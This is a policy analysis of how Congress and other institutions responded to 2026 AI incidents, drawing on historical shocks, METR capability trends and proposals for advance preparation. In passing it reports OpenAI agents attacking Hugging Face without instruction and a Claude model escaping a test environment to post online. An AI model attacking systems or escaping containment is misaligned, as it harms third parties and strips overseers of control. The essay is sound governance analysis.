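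Another proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack somebody. A bipartisan group of three House members now leads an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

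By early December, the AI measures that had advanced furthest in Congress concerned electricity costs and chip exports, not the incidents. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that includes protection against higher electricity bills caused by data centres. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

The push for limits on chip exports followed a separate shock. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Her former employer, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was already facing allegations of helping restricted chips reach Chinese buyers. Licensing records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese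 customers, though none had shipped by May. Unlike rules for AI laboratories, export limits let members of both parties criticise Trump's policy and be tough on China at the same time.

### Which older conflicts absorbed the incidents

By the agenda test, existing politics absorbed most of the official response. The September accord extended June's voluntary policy, and Democrats had been demanding binding rules long before either. The FRONTIER Act, Warner's testing plan and the fight over preemption all predate OpenAI's statement. The Kill Switch Act is less certain. It appeared two days after the statement, so its sponsors may have begun drafting it earlier, and Lieu also justified it by citing the administration's use of export controls to restrain two Anthropic models. The summer's events had more influence on the liability bill for hacking by agents and the caucus's plan to investigate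 incidents. But Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December, and making a proposal takes little effort.

The camps test gives a mixed result, because several existing conflicts could have absorbed the incidents and each divided people differently. The technology companies mostly returned to their earlier positions on open models and state laws. Progressive groups asked for an inquiry, but the Republican Congress did not hold one before the election. Yet the main safety bills had sponsors from both parties, and Hawley's views on liability are closer to those of many Democrats than to Trump's. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both distrust the industry.

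The dispute over data centres was fairly new, though it began before the July attack. Democrats were turning it into a party issue even though most Republican voters agreed with them about data centres. Much of the worry about AI was channelled into this dispute, which people could join without having a view on runaway agents. That made the worry politically useful but also changed the remedy, since blocking a data centre does not make a laboratory's tests safer.

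The conflict may yet move inside the Republican Party. Swarztrauber said before the election that losing the Senate could push Republicans towards tougher AI bills, and they lost it. Levin thought that Hawley or Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida might run for president in 2028 as an opponent of AI, against Vice-President JD Vance. Republican primary voters would then hear their own leaders take opposite positions on AI.

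## What happens if AI shocks come faster than governments can respond

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission took seven months to report. The delay mattered little because the country's reactors had hardly changed in that time. AI companies move much faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three successive models between July and October 2026, so a commission that began studying the newest model in July would have had two more to study by October.

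Some patterns from earlier shocks should hold even if AI progress is faster, because they come from people and procedures. Voters need no extra time to interpret an event through their existing loyalties. Advocates with a finished proposal will still be ahead of those who start writing after the shock, and elections and recesses will still interrupt legislatures.

Other patterns hold only when the technology changes little between shocks. Public attention may not have time to fade if AI companies cause another shock within weeks. New agencies usually outlast the public interest that created them, but they can end up enforcing rules written for the previous year's AI systems.

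### How long earlier responses took

The table shows the number of days from each of five shocks to the signing, adoption or final vote of the first major law or treaty that followed.

| Shock | First major law or treaty | Days | What people had drafted beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide, US news story of 15 July 1962 | Drug amendments, signed 10 October 1962 | 87 | A Senate bill from April 1961 |
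| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | German phase-out law, passed 30 June 2011 | 111 | A phase-out law from 2002 |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Two conventions, adopted 26 September 1986 | 153 | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Act creating NASA, signed 29 July 1958 | 298 | No bill for a civilian space agency |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, signed 1 August 1946 | 360 | A War Department plan, which Congress rejected for a bill written later |

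The three fastest responses reused an existing text and took 117 days on average, while the other two averaged 329 days. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this difference, but five cases that all ended in law can't establish it. The school-aid act that followed Sputnik doesn't fit the pattern, since its supporters had years of failed bills to draw on and still needed 333 days. Response times also depend on the starting date chosen. The American drug law took more than ten months if counted from the withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany.

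Governments can act faster when they don't need to pass a new law. German authorities ordered reactors to shut down within a week of the Fukushima accident, and the US Defense Department set up its advanced research agency four months after Sputnik.

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed an AI safety law, although members had several bills ready. OpenAI had confirmed 136 days earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the drug law and the German phase-out had each taken less time than that. The election campaign explains only part of the delay, since President Kennedy signed the drug law less than four weeks before the 1962 midterm elections. By then Kefauver had given up the parts of his bill that the industry most disliked, while in 2026 the supporters of AI regulation still disagreed about state laws.

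### How far AI could advance during one Congress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, since GPT-2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Four months is a moderate assumption between the two.

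If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

A Congress lasts 24 months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles six times and grows 64-fold.

| Doubling time | Growth in 87 days (the thalidomide response) | Growth in 360 days (the Hiroshima response) | Growth in a two-year Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.2 times | 11 times |
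| 4 months | 1.6 times | 7.8 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 15 times | 256 times |

If a model can do a day's work when a Congress first meets, its successors could do about two weeks' work by the end of that Congress at the slowest of these rates, and about three months' work at the middle one. A response as quick as the one to thalidomide would still deal with roughly the technology that prompted it, but one as slow as the response to Hiroshima might not.

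These figures are imprecise because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference as large as two years of growth at the seven-month rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the test suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already pass most of it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

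The tests may also overstate the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. It cites internal data from OpenAI showing that the length of tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Even if METR's trend is right, it means only that legislators may be regulating systems with very different abilities from those they held hearings about. A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't mean 64 times as many incidents or 64 times as much danger.

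AI progress may be accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. The published report omits most of the evidence METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers. Legislators who want to know how much time they have must therefore largely trust METR's judgement.

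Chan and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which AI systems do all the work of improving AI software. (Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.) In their model, the quality of the software, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, λ is how much an increase in labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software means more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Using central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Even during an 87-day response, there would then be as much progress as in 2.4 years at the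 present pace.

This calculation ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. The estimates come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down rather than accelerate. Acceleration is a possibility for governments to prepare for, but the calculation is not a forecast that it will happen during the next Congress.

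### Three views of AI warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy think a serious but limited incident could make pauses, limits on releasing models and compulsory oversight realistic, though these are now out of reach. As they see it, extreme risks from AI sound like science fiction to most politicians, and governments respond far more readily to a failure than to a prediction. An incident would give advocates a real failure to point to. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), sent eight days after OpenAI's statement, took this view of the Hugging Face attack. It warned Congress of a "narrowing window" to act before a worse disaster forced it to.

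Thalidomide and Chernobyl support this view, although the measures that passed only partly matched what each disaster seemed to call for. Three Mile Island frightened people in several countries but produced no treaty. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August to demand that it preserve its records, and the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Politicians of both parties were willing to discuss binding rules, but they had not passed a federal law by early December.

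Other campaigners think that hoping for a warning shot is both callous and mistaken. They expect incidents to be confusing, and argue that people will recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment causes thousands of deaths. Hospitals might at first blame power cuts, faulty updates or sabotage. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. These campaigners conclude that they have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming.

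*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier incidents that fit this description:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The news led to a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and then faded.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. It received little coverage.
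- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The essay suggests that the July incidents received more attention partly because the companies stressed how serious they were. That is plausible, but another difference is that nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. People directed the attacks in Mexico and those by the Chinese group, so officials could treat them as ordinary crime and espionage. A company's warnings can also make people more suspicious. An article in Lawfare uses the term "criti-hype" for warnings about AI that also advertise its power, and says OpenAI turned a real crisis to its advantage in this way.

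There is therefore good evidence for the predictions of confusion and dispute, but less for the prediction that people will soon forget. OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, which left little room to argue about who had caused the attack. In late November, members of Congress were still forming groups and rewriting bills in response to AI incidents.

A third group believes concern will keep growing without a disaster. They point out that far more people worry about advanced AI than 15 years ago, and that job losses could create pressure for action even if no system escapes control. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and this group expects politicians to treat the danger from AI differently once they realise that it threatens them personally, as a war would.

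Public opposition and rules can develop without an accident. Most Americans had come to oppose having a nuclear plant nearby before Three Mile Island, recombinant DNA led to research rules although it had injured nobody, and opposition to data centres grew into a national campaign issue. But concern about AI has not risen steadily. In Pew's surveys it jumped in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and was no higher in June 2026. Understanding a danger also does not guarantee agreement, since American and Soviet leaders both knew what the bomb could do and still failed to agree on controlling it.

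### Risk awareness moments

The idea of a "risk awareness moment" doesn't require choosing between these views. This is the point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An incident could bring it about, but so could a book, a film or a gradual change of mind among experts. Different groups can reach that point at different times, and which group matters depends on the measure. An agreement between laboratories might only require their leaders to be concerned, while a national law requires concern among legislators and perhaps the public.

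Such a moment might still change nothing. Governments may have too little time left to design good rules. People who become convinced that AI is dangerous may also come to see it as enormously useful and accept the risk. Rival governments may each want limits but distrust each other's promises, as they did in 1946.

By this definition, the heads of several AI companies may have had their moment by September 2026, when they asked for slower development, but Trump had not. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but almost no voters ranked it as their top issue when choosing a candidate for Congress. The concept helps explain why widespread alarm led to so few laws. But observers may recognise the moment only when an extreme measure passes, which is too late for the concept to help with prediction.

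### What speed might change

More frequent incidents could dull alarm or add to it. The idea that people will get used to them is mostly conjecture. National concern did not rise after the July attack, but many people were already worried, so this doesn't show that earlier incidents had dulled their reactions. The neglect of incidents before July doesn't show it either, because attention later increased.

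The evidence is better that shocks can build on one another through institutions. The American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants after Three Mile Island, and operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar cases. An unrelated scandal can also add to the pressure for regulation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December about the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that his conduct proved technology companies could not police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the hearings had made the wider debate on AI regulation more urgent. But the newest scandal may take up time that Congress might have spent on the previous one.

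If a shock comes too fast for party leaders to agree on a position, members may cooperate across party lines, as some did on AI bills within days of OpenAI's statement. Politicians may instead fall back on what they already believe. The evidence for this is stronger, because party affiliation predicted Americans' behaviour within weeks of Covid-19's arrival, and the AI industry returned to its old dispute over open models within days of OpenAI's statement. We can only guess how the parties would react to something unprecedented, such as mass unemployment within a few months.

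Urgency tends to shift decisions away from legislatures. After Fukushima, ministers acted first and parliament followed. In 2026 the companies decided which releases to cancel, and the executive branch handled much of the rest. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies widely released their most advanced models. It adds that this would not have prevented the July attack, because the attack involved a model that OpenAI was using internally. Officials can conveniently check models at release, but some of the danger arises before then.

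It is less certain that institutions keep the power they gain in an emergency. The War Department drafted the first bill on atomic energy but lost formal control of the technology within a year, although much of its secrecy survived. If AI emergencies came in quick succession, civilian institutions might never have enough time between them to take back control. This is conjecture, since none of the earlier technologies produced major shocks so close together.

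### Preparing before the next shock

Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow if AI progress accelerated rapidly, so governments must prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence appears. They want AI companies to give governments and outside auditors standard measurements, such as how much of their research AI is doing and how fast their software is improving. Auditors might also work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants. The reporting and audits would have to cover models that companies use only internally, which existing reporting laws cover poorly.

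Their proposals for responding quickly include emergency plans for sudden unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. They suggest working out in advance how to pause particular research in data centres, and running war games to find out what officials would do. They also recommend integrating AI safely into government work so that agencies can act faster. That could speed up drafting and analysis, but it can't shorten a negotiation between two parties that disagree. Officials would also have to check the AI systems' advice when they may still be deciding whether those systems are reliable.

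A related approach is to draft legislation before it has the votes to pass. For example, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan formally introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. The bill grew out of a draft they had published in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Having a text ready saves weeks, but it doesn't settle the fight over state laws, which has held up AI bills since 2025. Legislators would need to settle at least part of that fight in calmer times, or write separate bills so that a dispute over one doesn't block the others.

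Before the next shock, Congress could also pass a law whose stricter provisions take effect only after a specified event. For example, auditors might already have access to a company, and a serious escape by one of its models might automatically require a pause until they reported. Legislators would then argue about the trigger beforehand instead of about the remedy during an emergency. It would be hard to choose a trigger that still makes sense after two years of progress, especially since METR is struggling to build tests that today's models can't pass.

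Some House members have taken a smaller step by forming the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can look into incidents but can't order a company to do anything. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus has more than two dozen members and will draw on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when it looks into an incident.

The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to slow the technology instead. In early December it began a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws. He is right that slowing AI would close the gap between AI shocks and government responses. But a compulsory pause would itself need a law or an agreement between companies, so it faces the same delay it is meant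 to address.

### The case against laws written in a hurry

Legislators who write a law during a crisis may misunderstand the problem or give officials too much power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared two days after OpenAI's statement, is an example of the first danger. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The bill might therefore not apply to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because the attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

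It also applies only if a company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model would not qualify at first. If companies replace their models every few months, the most advanced one might never qualify, unless the rules treat successive versions as a single system.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, German authorities hastily ordered the shutdown of two reactors at Biblis. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled the order unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given the operator a proper hearing first. By then parliament had closed the reactors permanently, so the ruling did not reopen them.

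Taking longer to write a law does not guarantee that it will fit the problem better. The European Commission drafted its AI law without the pressure of an emergency and still left out rules for general-purpose models. The American drug law of 1962 passed quickly and worked well, mainly because Kefauver's staff had prepared for it. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, so its sponsors could correct it. These examples suggest that legislators should write early and revise often, as the National Institutes of Health did with its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

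UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, but the first people to know about an incident would still be employees of the company that might be fined.

Drafting emergency powers in advance does less to prevent their abuse. Chan and colleagues, who support such powers, warn that a government could use badly designed ones to slow every company except one it favours. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a contract dispute. Time limits, court review and published reasons would make abuse harder, but each would also take time, and emergency powers are meant to let governments act quickly.
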